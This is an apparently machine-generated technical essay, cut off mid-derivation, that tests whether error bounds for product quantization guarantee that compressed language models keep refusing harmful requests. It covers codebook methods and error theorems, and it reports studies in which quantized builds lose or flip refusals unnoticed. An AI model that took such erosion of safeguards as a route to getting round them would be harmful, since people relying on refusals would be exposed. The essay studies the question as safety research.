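# Does bounded output error under product quantization preserve refusals in compressed language models?

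## Compressed models, refusals and the claim to be tested

Product quantization shrinks a trained language model by replacing short groups of its numbers with entries from learned codebooks, so the file can store a short index in place of each group. The supporting theory bounds how far each layer's output moves, usually on average over many inputs. Developers also train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help culturing a dangerous pathogen. One might infer that if compression hardly changes the outputs, the compressed model should still refuse whatever the original refused. This may often be true, but it depends on several largely unrelated assumptions.

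### Tokens, weights and layers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. (Beam, the open model that Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, has a vocabulary of about 152,000.) The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

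p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It appends that token to the text and repeats the process. Suppose a user has asked for something harmful and only three tokens could open the reply: "I" with a logit of 12, "Here" with 9 and "To" with 8. These invented logits give probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. If the reply opens with "I", the next token will probably be "can't", whereas a reply that opens with "Here" will probably go on to help.

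Most of the arithmetic between the input tokens and the logits happens in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W of learned weights to produce y = Wx, so each entry of y is a weighted sum of the entries of x. Compression replaces W with a slightly different matrix Ŵ. The layer output error is the resulting change in output for the same input, (Ŵ − W)x.

The output error depends on the input as well as on how the weights are rounded. For example, a row with weights 0.31 and −0.12 might be stored as 0.3 and −0.1. For the input (2, 5), the output then changes from 0.02 to 0.10, an error of 0.08. For the input (2, 0.5), it changes from 0.56 to 0.55, an error of −0.01.

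### Why people compress models, and what they check

Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, more memory than many laptops have free. Post-training quantization stores the trained weights at lower precision, without retraining the model. At 4.5 bits per weight, the same model needs 4.5 gigabytes. The extra half bit stores scaling factors, which a fair count includes. Labels such as "2-bit" often exclude these factors and the parts of the model stored at higher precision. For example, Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, measured one "2-bit" build at 2.79 bits per weight. A build here is one compressed copy of a model, made by one method with one set of settings.

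Many methods also run sample text, called calibration data, through the original model to record what each layer receives. They then use their limited precision where errors would matter most on that text. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) compressed a coding model of 3 billion weights with and without calibration, holding everything else fixed. At three low-bit settings, the uncalibrated builds solved none of 164 programming tasks, while the calibrated ones solved between 76 and 113.

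People who run models on their own machines normally use compressed builds. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* surveyed about 175,000 internet-reachable computers running Ollama, a popular program for using models locally. It found that 4-bit formats made up 72% of the formats observed and 16-bit formats 19%. The most common format, Q4_K_M, rounds weights in blocks with a scale for each block and has no learned codebook, so the survey shows how common compression is but provides little evidence about product quantization. Machines left open to the internet are also not a random sample of users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that quantized derivatives account for only 4% of downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, though that figure excludes copies that people compress themselves or download from Ollama's own library.

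People also tend not to update local installations. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned for exposed Ollama servers every day for a year. Of the addresses running a version without the fix for one of five known security flaws, at most 2.9% upgraded in place. These upgrades were to the server program, not the model files, but the low rate suggests that a bad model build could stay in use long after it is downloaded.

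The person who makes a build is often not the developer of the model. According to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, third parties often make 4-bit copies with a single command, and capability is usually all that anyone checks. One standard measure is perplexity, which records how well the model predicts a reference text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ_i log p(token i, given the tokens before it) )

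A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The other standard measure is accuracy on tasks with known answers, such as arithmetic or multiple-choice questions. Both measures let developers compare builds quickly and inexpensively, without anyone reading and judging the replies. They also track what most users want from a model. But the usual reference texts and task sets contain no requests the model should refuse, and *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports builds with stable quality scores and fewer refusals.

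Patodiya found no record of functional testing in the public registries that distribute compressed models, and then ran all 305 eligible code-capable files in Ollama's official library. Seven of them solved at most six of the 164 tasks, yet still streamed text at normal speed without crashing. If files this defective can appear in an official library, a file that has only lost some refusals is unlikely to be noticed.

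One exception is Reflection AI, which tested compressed builds of Beam on its own 15-category safety suite. The original declined harmful requests, or steered the user to some other kind of help, 88.9% of the time. A 4-bit build did so 88.5% of the time and an 8-bit build 89.7%. These shifts, meaning net changes in a rate between the original and a build, are small. Some individual categories shifted more at 4 bits. The rate for violence fell from 88.8% to 86.5%, and the rate for adult sexual content rose from 96.0% to 98.3%. The overall rate can also stay steady while responses flip in both directions, with the build answering some requests that the original refused and refusing others that it answered. The claim inferred from bounded error is stronger than a steady rate, since it requires the build to refuse the same requests as the original.

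### How safety training produces refusals

Learning to predict ordinary text does not make a model decline requests. Developers add that behaviour afterwards, and Beam is a well-documented case. Reflection AI first gave a model a written safety policy and a request, and had it produce several candidate replies with their reasoning. A second model judged the candidates and discarded those that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. Reflection AI trained Beam on the surviving replies with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the behaviour had to come from the weights. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the data at this stage.

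In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, a judge scored the model's replies. Refusing or redirecting a harmful request passed and answering it failed, while the reverse applied to harmless requests. The two goals conflict. During this stage, Beam's refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms and its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage merged the safety-trained model with a more capable one, which moved both figures most of the way back. Further changes to the weights can evidently shift the boundary between refusing and answering.

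Refusals are often formulaic. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) lists the most common openings in several models' safe replies to 2,000 harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 began 249 replies with "I can't accommodate that request" and 246 with "I can't fulfill that request", while Mistral's most common opening was the milder "It's important to note that". In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. Opening words can also mislead, since some replies start with an apology and then help anyway, so a reply counts as a refusal when, as a whole, it declines to do what the request asks.

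A company that serves a model over the internet can add safeguards outside the model. When *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 7,664 prompts, a separate classifier blocked 794 of them before they reached the model, and the model itself refused another 790. Someone who downloads a compressed model gets no such classifier unless they install one, so any refusals come from the model's weights, which compression alters.

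### Three senses of "rare"

Calling refusal "rare" can mean that refusals are uncommon in ordinary traffic, that they are uncommon in the calibration data, or that failures to refuse are uncommon. Each meaning has different implications for whether rarity is a reason to expect compression to damage refusal.

Requests that call for refusal are rare in ordinary traffic. Reflection AI ran 13 open models on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the models refused between 1.7% and 4.3% of the prompts. Toxic prompts had already been removed from the collection, so the share in raw traffic is presumably higher. In *RAW*, a study of how users of chat services react to refusals, Kireyev (2026) found that refusals were concentrated in the small part of the traffic that a moderation classifier marks as at all risky. Within that part, Llama-2-13b-chat, an older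 model from Meta, refused 68% of prompts. An average over everyday use therefore gives little weight to the prompts where nearly all refusals occur.

Requests for dangerous help may not occur in calibration data at all. Patodiya calibrated on either 51,200 tokens of Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2 or 1.5 megabytes of Python source code, and neither dataset is a collection of user requests to a chatbot. How rare such requests are in calibration data depends on the text chosen, not on users, and whoever compresses the model can choose different text.

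A failure to refuse may also be rare among the requests that call for refusal. Beam declined or redirected 94.7% of clearly harmful requests. Ferrara found that a 27-billion-weight Qwen model refused 98% of directly harmful requests in every compressed build, down to 1.13 bits per weight. A build could double the failure rate, from about 2% to 4%, while the refusal rate fell only from 98% to 96%. A model may also, by chance, refuse a prompt once and answer it another time. Kireyev's logs include an identically worded prompt that the open model Vicuna-13b refused in one conversation and answered in another, so one refusal in a test is weak evidence that the model would refuse every time.

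On plainly harmful prompts, however, refusal is common. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports refusal rates of 59.7% to 98.4% on harmful test suites, compared with 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look alarming. Harmful prompts are unusual inputs, but models are heavily trained to refuse them, so a loss of precision need not eliminate refusals.

### The inference in four premises

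Set out in full, the argument from bounded error to preserved refusals runs as follows.

1. The method keeps layer output error small. For each matrix that it compresses, Ŵx stays close to Wx, in a sense that the theory makes exact.
2. An error that is small on average is small on the inputs that call for refusal. The average may run over calibration data or over an assumed distribution of inputs, and harmful requests must not be an exception to it.
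3. A small output error leaves the chosen tokens unchanged. The errors of many layers reach the logits together, and the token that was on top has to stay there.
4. Refusals consist of token choices with enough margin to survive. The margin is the gap in logit between the top token and the next best one, which was 3 in the example of "I" and "Here".

If all four hold, the compressed model still refuses the requests that the original refused.

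The premises need different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 is mathematical, and what it establishes depends on which error a theorem bounds and under what assumptions. Premise 2 is about how two sets of inputs are related, so no property of the compression method alone can establish it. Premises 3 and 4 depend on each other. A very small error can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, so premise 3 can hold only for token choices whose margin exceeds the error. Premise 4 is that the token choices that produce a refusal have such a margin.

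If a premise is false, the guarantee fails, but that does not show that compressed models stop refusing. Ferrara's most compressed build kept refusing directly harmful requests, and that result does not depend on any theorem. A build could also fully satisfy premise 1 and still answer a request that the original refused. The following sections check the premises in this order, and then the conclusion, against what researchers have measured in compressed models.

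## How product quantization stores a weight matrix

Product quantization comes from image search, where it was used to find the stored vector closest to a query without keeping every vector in memory at full precision. A typical image descriptor in that field has 128 numbers. Encoding each descriptor directly as a 64-bit code would require a codebook of 2^64 representative vectors, far more than any computer could hold. In *Product Quantization for Nearest Neighbor Search*, Jégou, Douze and Schmid (2011) instead split the descriptor into eight pieces of 16 numbers and gave each position its own codebook of 256 entries. Because entries from different codebooks can be combined freely, 8 × 256 = 2,048 short vectors can represent 256^8 = 2^64 different descriptors.

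The rows of a weight matrix are also a collection of vectors. *FASQ* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure to the linear layers of language models, using only the weights and no calibration data.

### The algorithm

Take a matrix W with one row per output and one column per input.

1. Cut the columns into consecutive groups of equal width, usually two. Each row then falls into short sub-vectors, and the sub-vectors from the same columns form a subspace. A matrix with 4,096 columns has 2,048 subspaces of width two, each containing one sub-vector from every row.
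2. Run k-means clustering separately in each subspace. K-means starts from K provisional centroids, assigns every sub-vector to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of the sub-vectors assigned to it, and repeats until little changes. The result is usually good but not necessarily the best possible.
3. Keep the centroids, which are the codebook for that subspace, and one index per sub-vector giving its centroid. With 256 centroids, an index fits in one byte. The original weights are no longer needed.
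4. To run the layer, cut the input vector x into matching pieces. For each output, fetch the row's centroid in each subspace, take its dot product with the matching piece of the input, and add up the results.

In symbols, output j is

ŷ_j = Σ_s x_s · c_s[i(s, j)]

where x_s is piece s of the input, i(s, j) is the index stored for row j in subspace s, and c_s[i] is centroid i in the codebook for that subspace. FASQ sometimes computes these dot products as needed and sometimes tabulates them in advance, depending on how many tokens it is processing, but the sum is the same.

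The input stays at full precision, so apart from ordinary arithmetic rounding, all of the layer's output error comes from the change in the weights.

### A worked example

Suppose a matrix row is (0.9, −0.4, 0.2, 0.7). With sub-vectors of width two, it splits into (0.9, −0.4) and (0.2, 0.7). Suppose also that running k-means on this row and many others has produced two codebooks of four centroids each.

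| Index | Codebook 1 | Squared distance from (0.9, −0.4) | Codebook 2 | Squared distance from (0.2, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.02 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.90 |
| 1 | (−0.6, 0.3) | 2.74 | (−0.3, −0.7) | 2.21 |
| 2 | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.09 | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.02 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.6) | 1.64 | (−0.8, 0.4) | 1.09 |

The nearest centroids are entry 0 in the first codebook and entry 2 in the second, so the file stores the pair (0, 2). The reconstructed row is (1.0, −0.5, 0.1, 0.8). Each weight differs from the original by 0.1, and the squared weight error is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. The total squared error is always the sum of the squared errors of the pieces, so the algorithm can handle each subspace separately.

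For the input (2, 1, 1, 3), the original row gives 1.8 − 0.4 + 0.2 + 2.1 = 3.7. The compressed layer computes two dot products, (2, 1) · (1.0, −0.5) = 1.5 and (1, 3) · (0.1, 0.8) = 2.5, which sum to 4.0. The output error is 0.3. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), both versions give 1.4 because the four changes in the weights cancel.

The indices take 4 bits, while the four 16-bit weights they replace take 64. But the two codebooks hold 16 numbers, which take 256 bits at 16 bits each, so this method saves space only if many rows share the codebooks.

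### The storage arithmetic

Qiao and colleagues give the size of a compressed layer, in bits, as

16 × K × (columns) + log₂ K × (subspaces) × (rows)

The first term is the size of the codebooks and the second is the size of the indices. A 4,096 by 4,096 layer with sub-vectors of width two and 256 centroids per subspace needs 16 × 256 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 bits for its codebooks. The layer has the same number of weights, so this is 1 bit per weight. The indices need 8 × 2,048 × 4,096 = 67,108,864 bits, or 4 bits per weight. The total is 5 bits per weight, about 31% of the 16-bit size.

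For these settings, the formula puts the codebook at 6.25% of the original layer and 20% of the compressed one, but a remark beside the formula in the paper puts it at less than 1% of the layer. Qiao and colleagues also delete duplicate centroids, so the formula gives an upper limit. But to get below 1% of the original layer, they would have to delete more than four-fifths of the centroids, and k-means is unlikely to produce so many duplicates.

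Their measured file sizes also suggest a larger storage overhead. For Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, two methods that store plain 4-bit weights take up 34.8% of the 16-bit size, while FASQ with 4-bit indices takes up 37.0%. The codebooks therefore seem to add about 2% of the original model's size. Both figures exceed 31% mainly because the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, stays at 16 bits. The overhead per weight is smaller for matrices with more rows, because each codebook serves one sub-vector per row. With 256 centroids, it is a quarter of a bit per weight for a matrix with 16,384 rows and 4 bits per weight for one with 1,024.

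The paper's label for this setting, "effective 4-bit", counts only the indices.

### How well it works on Llama-3-8B

Qiao and colleagues compared FASQ with several methods that round weights individually. Round-to-nearest only rounds, while GPTQ also adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset earlier rounding errors, and AWQ rescales the weights that matter most for typical inputs. GPTQ and AWQ need calibration data. The accuracy figures below are averages over five multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science. All the FASQ builds use sub-vectors of width two.

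| Build | Calibration data | Size (% of 16-bit) | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 100 | 6.14 | 68.8 |
| FASQ, 1,024 centroids | No | 49.0 | 6.3 | 68.2 |
| FASQ, 512 centroids | No | 41.9 | 6.4 | 68.0 |
| FASQ, 256 centroids | No | 37.0 | 6.7 | 67.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | Yes | 35.7 | 6.6 | 67.7 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | Yes | 35.7 | 6.5 | 67.3 |
| Round-to-nearest, 4-bit | No | 35.7 | 8.7 | 61.5 |
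| FASQ, 128 centroids | No | 33.2 | 7.4 | 66.0 |
| AWQ, 3-bit | Yes | 30.2 | 8.2 | 64.4 |

The paper says that FASQ is more accurate than 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. With 256 centroids, it beats AWQ by only 0.1 points, with a slightly larger file and slightly worse perplexity. Tseng, Chee and colleagues (2024), who developed another codebook method, note in *QuIP#* that scores on such tests can differ by up to 0.5% even for the same 16-bit model, so it seems fairer to call this a tie. But FASQ beats round-to-nearest, the other method without calibration, by 6.3 points, so learned codebooks evidently preserve accuracy far better than simple rounding at a similar size.

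### Weight error and output error

K-means places the centroids so as to make the weights themselves change as little as possible. The quantity it reduces is the plain weight error, the sum of all the squared changes:

‖Ŵ − W‖² = Σ (ŵ − w)²

Users never see the weights, only what the model does with them. *And the Bit Goes Down* (2019), an earlier work on compressing neural networks, pointed out that a layer whose weights hardly change can still produce noticeably different outputs. It therefore minimized the error in the outputs on representative inputs. Most recent codebook methods for language models do the same, using the average squared output error over the calibration inputs x:

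average of ‖(Ŵ − W)x‖² = tr( (Ŵ − W) H (Ŵ − W)ᵀ ), where H is the average of xxᵀ

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix H records how large each input coordinate tends to be and which coordinates vary together, so errors count for more on weights that are usually multiplied by large inputs. Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti (2026) observe in *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* that the formula reduces to the plain weight error when the matrix of inputs is the identity. Minimizing weight error thus amounts to assuming that all input coordinates are equally large and unrelated.

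The two objectives can lead to different centroids. In the worked example, suppose the calibration inputs to the first two columns are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Entry 0, the nearest centroid, changes the weights by (0.1, −0.1). This gives output errors of 0.9 and 1.1, with a mean square of 1.01. Entry 2 is further away but leaves the first weight unchanged. Its errors are 0.3 and −0.3, with a mean square of 0.09, so a calibrated method would choose it. On a later input of (1, 10), however, entry 2 produces an error of 3.0, while entry 0 would have produced an error of magnitude 0.9.

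*When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) proves a general version of this for a layer with two weights. Even when two quantized versions of the layer both have arbitrarily small calibration errors, the one with the smaller error can do worse on a new input.

Calibration usually helps on ordinary text. In *GPTVQ*, van Baalen, Kuzmin and colleagues (2024) clustered pairs of weights in Llama-2-7B with and without calibration inputs. At 3 bits per weight, perplexity was 6.95 with calibration and 8.23 without, compared with 5.47 for the original model. At 4 bits the gap was smaller, with 5.78 with calibration and 5.97 without. They calibrated and tested on text from WikiText-2, so these results show a gain only for inputs similar to the calibration data.

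Qiao and colleagues count the absence of calibration as an advantage, because calibration text may differ from what users send. Without it, no sample of text can bias FASQ's choice of centroids towards one kind of input. But nothing in the procedure keeps the output error small on any particular kind of input either, including requests that the model should refuse.

### Related codebook methods

The simplest related method is vector quantization with one codebook for all positions. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, a single codebook of 256 pairs takes up a negligible 8,192 bits, but the same 256 pairs must serve every column of the matrix. *And the Bit Goes Down* calls a scheme with one shared codebook product quantization, and van Baalen and colleagues remark that others often do so too. Ordinary k-means fits the codebook to minimize weight error, while the version in *And the Bit Goes Down*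 minimizes output error.

Van Baalen and colleagues propose GPTVQ, which gives each block of weights its own codebook and minimizes output error on calibration data. Its main addition is error compensation, taken from GPTQ. It quantizes a few columns at a time, then adjusts the remaining columns to cancel as much of the error as possible. For example, if columns 1 and 3 usually receive similar inputs and quantization raises a weight in column 1 by 0.1, GPTVQ lowers the weight in column 3 by about 0.1 before quantizing it. The correction works only when the two inputs are similar.

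The full method makes a large difference at very low precision. With pairs of weights at 2 index bits each, k-means on Llama-2-7B gave a perplexity of 948 even with calibration inputs, which makes the model unusable. GPTVQ reached 7.97 at 2.25 bits per weight. But k-means without calibration can do much better than 948 with more codebooks. FASQ reports a perplexity of 6.04 on the same model with 2.5 index bits per weight. The compressed file was 24.1% of the original size, or 3.9 bits per weight averaged over the whole model.

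AQLM, from Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization*, represents each group of weights, typically eight, as a sum of entries from several codebooks. Product quantization places short codewords end to end, whereas each AQLM codeword covers the whole group. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs*, explain the same contrast in a survey of the wider family. Because the codewords overlap, AQLM cannot choose each one separately. It starts from k-means, with each further codebook fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. It then alternates between a search over combinations of indices and adjustments to the codebooks, at each step reducing the output error on calibration data. Finally, it tunes several layers together so that their joint output matches the original. At 2.29 bits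 per weight, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 6.29, compared with 5.12 for the original. (The original scores better here than in the GPTVQ tests because the model sees longer stretches of text.)

QuIP# uses a fixed codebook instead of learning one. It first multiplies the weight matrix by random rotations, which mix each weight with many others and so spread out unusually large values. The rotated weights in every layer roughly follow a bell curve, so the same codebook works for all of them. Tseng and colleagues build it from the E8 lattice, a regular arrangement of points that gives the densest possible packing of spheres in eight dimensions. The codebook has 65,536 entries, each representing a group of eight weights, which works out to 2 bits per weight. The software generates these entries from a one-kilobyte table. When the model runs, it applies matching rotations to the layer's inputs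 and outputs, so the rotations alone do not change the result.

QuIP# also minimizes output error on calibration data. Its rounding step passes errors from one group of weights to the next, much as GPTVQ does, and has a proven bound on the expected error. At 2 bits on Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 11.2 with rotation and ordinary rounding, 8.22 with the lattice added, and 6.19 after further tuning. However, the bell curve is an idealization. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes it as the model researchers design these codebooks for, "not a theorem about the weights they receive".

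*Leech Lattice Vector Quantization for Efficient LLM Compression* (van der Ouderaa, van Baalen et al., 2026) extends the idea to groups of 24 weights. At 2 bits per weight, the codebook has about 281 trillion points, and the software computes each point from its index instead of storing them. Quantizing numbers in longer groups can reduce the error at the same number of bits. On normally distributed data at 2 bits per number, rounding each number to an evenly spaced grid gives a mean squared error of 0.15, compared with 0.078 for the best Leech version. No method can go below 0.0625. The Leech method also uses corrections like GPTQ's to minimize output error on calibration data.

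Their tests also show how much a fixed codebook can depend on the rotation. On Llama-2-7B, the E8 codebook gave a perplexity of 7.96 with rotation and 106 without it. Without rotation, one Leech version was even worse, at 192, but another that stores the length and direction of each group separately reached 7.27.

Another kind of objective weights errors by their effect on the model's final predictions, not just on the output of one layer. *RSAVQ* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this within product quantization. It estimates how sensitive the model's loss is to weight changes in different directions, then steers the errors towards the directions that affect the loss least. The loss must be computed on some set of texts, so this method still depends on data.

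The choice of calibration text therefore matters for all of these methods except plain k-means. Van Baalen and colleagues used 128 passages from WikiText-2. Egiazarian and colleagues used part of RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the training text for Meta's first Llama models. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues used 6,100 sequences of educational web text. These texts, like Patodiya's, do not consist of chatbot requests, so requests a model should refuse have little or no direct influence on which errors the methods avoid.

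## What the error bounds guarantee

Premise 1 is that compression keeps each layer's output error small. Anyone with the original and compressed weights can measure this error on sample inputs. A theorem can also bound the error on untested inputs, or relate it to something easier to compute, such as the weight error that k-means reduces. Most theorems proved for language models bound an average error. The few that cover every case allow much larger errors than usually occur.

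### The average output error

Let D = Ŵ − W be the weight error of a layer, so the output error for an input x is Dx. Let S be the average of xxᵀ over some collection of inputs. For calibration inputs, S is the matrix H from the previous section, and the formula given there follows in two steps.

The squared length of any vector v equals the trace of vvᵀ. For the output error, this gives

‖Dx‖² = tr( (Dx)(Dx)ᵀ ) = tr( D xxᵀ Dᵀ )

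D is the same for every input, so averaging over the inputs only replaces xxᵀ with S:

average of ‖Dx‖² = tr( D S Dᵀ )

This trace identity holds exactly for any compression method and any collection of inputs. But S depends on the collection, and so does the average error.

The identity also connects output error to the plain weight error, ‖D‖²:

tr( D S Dᵀ ) ≤ (largest eigenvalue of S) × ‖D‖²

The largest eigenvalue is the mean square of the inputs along the direction in which they are largest. A small weight error therefore guarantees a small average output error, provided the inputs are not very large in any direction. In *QAM-W*, Sharma and Dobek (2026) compressed several models with a codebook for pairs of rotated weights and with rival methods. The amount by which the inputs amplified the weight error ranged from 0.55 to 5.5 across layers and methods, so equal weight errors can produce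 output errors that differ tenfold.

Product quantization cuts the columns of D into blocks D_1, D_2 and so on, one per subspace. The blocks' weight errors simply add up, but the output error has extra terms:

tr( D S Dᵀ ) = Σ_s tr( D_s S_ss D_sᵀ ) + Σ_{s≠t} tr( D_s S_st D_tᵀ )

Here S_st is the part of S that pairs the coordinates of subspace s with those of subspace t. The second sum vanishes if the pieces of the input are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, errors from different subspaces can cancel or reinforce each other. In the previous section's example, the weight errors were (0.1, −0.1) in one subspace and (−0.1, 0.1) in the other. Inputs of the form (a, b, a, b) produce no output error, while inputs of the form (a, b, −a, −b) produce an error of 0.2(a − b), whose square is twice the sum of the two subspaces' squared errors.

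With M subspaces, the average squared output error can reach M times the sum of the subspaces' separate errors. A layer with 4,096 columns has 2,048 subspaces of width two, and it would reach this limit only if all 2,048 errors shifted the output by the same amount in the same direction on typical inputs. This is very unlikely, but k-means doesn't account for how the subspaces interact, so nothing in the algorithm prevents the errors from partly reinforcing one another.

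### From codebook distortion to loss

*BARQ* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem for learned codebooks. Its method refines a codebook in which some entries serve few or no weights. It gives every entry an equal share of the weight groups, moves each entry to the average of its share, and then returns to assigning each group to its nearest entry. The theorem concerns the codebook's distortion, which is the squared weight error with each coordinate multiplied by an importance factor computed from calibration data.

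According to the theorem, distortion is exactly proportional to the average squared output error of a layer if three conditions hold:

- The input coordinates are uncorrelated, so that S is diagonal.
- Each group of weights comes from neighbouring columns of a single row, and groups that share a codebook come from the same columns.
- The importance factor of each coordinate is proportional to its mean square, with the same constant throughout the layer.

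This is the trace identity without the correlation terms. Product quantization meets the grouping condition by construction. Plain k-means, which FASQ uses, meets the condition on importance factors only if all input coordinates have the same mean square. Even the software that Cui and colleagues use may not meet this condition exactly, because the software averages factors derived from the inverse of a curvature matrix.

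The least realistic assumption is that a layer's inputs are uncorrelated. In *QuIP*, the predecessor of QuIP#, Chee, Cai and colleagues (2023) measured how well the inputs predict one another. For each input, they calculated the mean square of the part that no weighted sum of the later inputs in column order can reproduce. If the inputs were uncorrelated, these values would add up to the same total as the mean squares of the full inputs. In OPT models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights, they added up to at most 65% of that total. OPT is an old model family, but there is little reason to expect the inputs of newer models to be uncorrelated.

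The theorem also covers the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. With distortion summed over all layers,

loss of the build = loss of the original + ½ × distortion, to within η

The term η accounts for everything the approximation leaves out. Its size depends on the slope of the loss at the original weights, on the mismatch between the importance factors and the true curvature of the loss, and on a remainder that grows with the cube of the weight error. The remainder is negligible when weight errors are small, but Cui and colleagues point out that small errors alone do not remove the slope or the mismatch. The theorem therefore guarantees that refining a codebook lowers the loss only when the distortion falls by more than twice the sum of the η terms before and after refinement.

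Refinement lowered perplexity in 54 of 60 paired comparisons with GPTVQ. With 256-entry codebooks, it cut the importance-weighted error by 81% to 83% on three Llama models, and perplexity fell by an average of 10.4% across six models. With 4-entry codebooks, the weighted error fell by about 2% to 5%, but perplexity rose in several comparisons. Distortion is therefore a useful but imprecise guide to perplexity.

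### The linearity theorem

A simpler rule comes from Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*. They introduce HIGGS, a method that rotates the weights and then rounds them, singly or in small groups, to a fixed grid designed for normally distributed numbers. Their theorem predicts perplexity from the relative weight error of each layer, t_l² = ‖D_l‖² / ‖W_l‖²:

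expected perplexity of the build ≈ perplexity of the original + Σ_l α_l t_l²

The constant α_l measures how sensitive the model is to errors in layer l. It depends on the model but not on the compression method, so the formula should apply to learned codebooks as well as to grids.

The theorem relies on a Taylor expansion of perplexity around the trained weights. It assumes that perplexity is smooth near those weights, that they sit at a local minimum of perplexity, and that perplexity curves equally in every direction within a layer. The slope is zero at a local minimum, so the leading effect of a small weight error is quadratic. Equal curvature means that this effect depends on the size of the error within each layer, but not on its direction.

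Malinovskii and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B, using grids of one to five dimensions with between 9 and 4,096 points. Predicted and measured perplexity agreed closely above about 3 bits per weight and diverged below that. The comparison between grids also fits the theory. At 3.25 bits, moving from two to three to four dimensions reduces the expected weight error, and perplexity fell from 7.11 to 6.81 to 6.64. (The original model scored 5.61.)

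The formula is an approximation, though, and gives no upper limit on the damage. It also fits some models and methods better than others. The theorem assumes that a model's weights minimize perplexity on a reference text, unless rounding is random and correct on average. Choosing the nearest codeword is neither, and there is no particular reason to expect chat models to meet the assumption, since developers train them to give good replies. Malinovskii and colleagues say that their result does not directly apply to methods such as GPTQ and QuIP, which minimize output error on calibration data. These methods steer errors into directions that matter less, so they do less harm than the size of the weight error alone would suggest.

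### A limit for every input

One elementary bound involves no averaging at all. The norm of a matrix, ‖D‖₂, is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. By definition, then,

‖Dx‖ ≤ ‖D‖₂ × ‖x‖ for every input x

The bound applies to rare inputs as well as common ones. If it were small enough, no input could be an exception, and premise 2 would be unnecessary. But it is too large for that, as a hypothetical but plausible layer can illustrate.

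Suppose a 4,096 by 4,096 layer has weights with a typical size of 0.02, compression changes each weight by about 0.002, or 10%, and every input coordinate has size 1, so ‖x‖ = 64. A typical output is then about 0.02 × 64 = 1.28. If the weight errors are unrelated to the input, a typical output changes by 0.002 × 64 = 0.128.

The same bound, applied to a single row of D, limits the change in one output for every such input. The row has length 0.002 × 64 = 0.128, so the output can change by as much as 0.128 × 64 = 8.2. That is 64 times the typical change and more than six times the typical output. The change is this large only if the input points in exactly the same direction as the row, which a random input in 4,096 dimensions will almost never do.

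If this layer produced the logits directly, a typical error of 0.128 would leave "I" ahead of "Here" in the earlier example, where the margin was 3, but the bound could not guarantee that order. To guarantee it for every input, no logit could move by more than 1.5, so the weight errors would have to be about 5.5 times smaller. Each extra bit roughly halves the error, so this layer alone would need about two and a half more bits per weight.

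If the errors behave like independent noise, ‖D‖₂ is about 0.256 and the error in the whole output vector has length at most 16.4, only twice its typical length of 8.2. But this bound doesn't show how the error is divided among the 4,096 outputs, and the choice of token depends on individual logits.

Real inputs widen the gap. Chee and colleagues found that most of the input matrices S in OPT models are nearly low-rank. In the vast majority, fewer than a quarter of the eigenvalues exceeded 1% of the largest, so ordinary inputs vary mainly along a small share of the directions. A calibrated method can put large weight errors in the remaining directions while adding almost no output error on calibration data, but the norm bound has to cover those directions too.

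Zhang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models*, extends worst-case analysis from one layer to an attention block followed by L further layers, in a simplified model that omits normalization. The theorem keeps the output within ε of the original for every input in a fixed range, provided that no weight changes by more than an amount proportional to

ε / (H × N_h × n^(L+3))

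where H is the width, N_h the number of attention heads and n the number of bits. For a width of 4,096, 32 heads, two layers and 4 bits, the denominator is about 134 million. The theorem leaves the constant of proportionality open, so this is not a usable tolerance, but it shows how demanding a guarantee for every input becomes. The theorem is also stated for weights in an n-bit format, not for learned codebooks.

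### Guarantees for rounding one weight at a time

The most detailed theory concerns GPTQ, also known as OPTQ, which rounds weights to an evenly spaced grid. Suppose step j moves its weight, as already adjusted for earlier errors, by r_j to reach the grid. The average squared error of one output on the calibration data is then

Σ_j r_j² T_j

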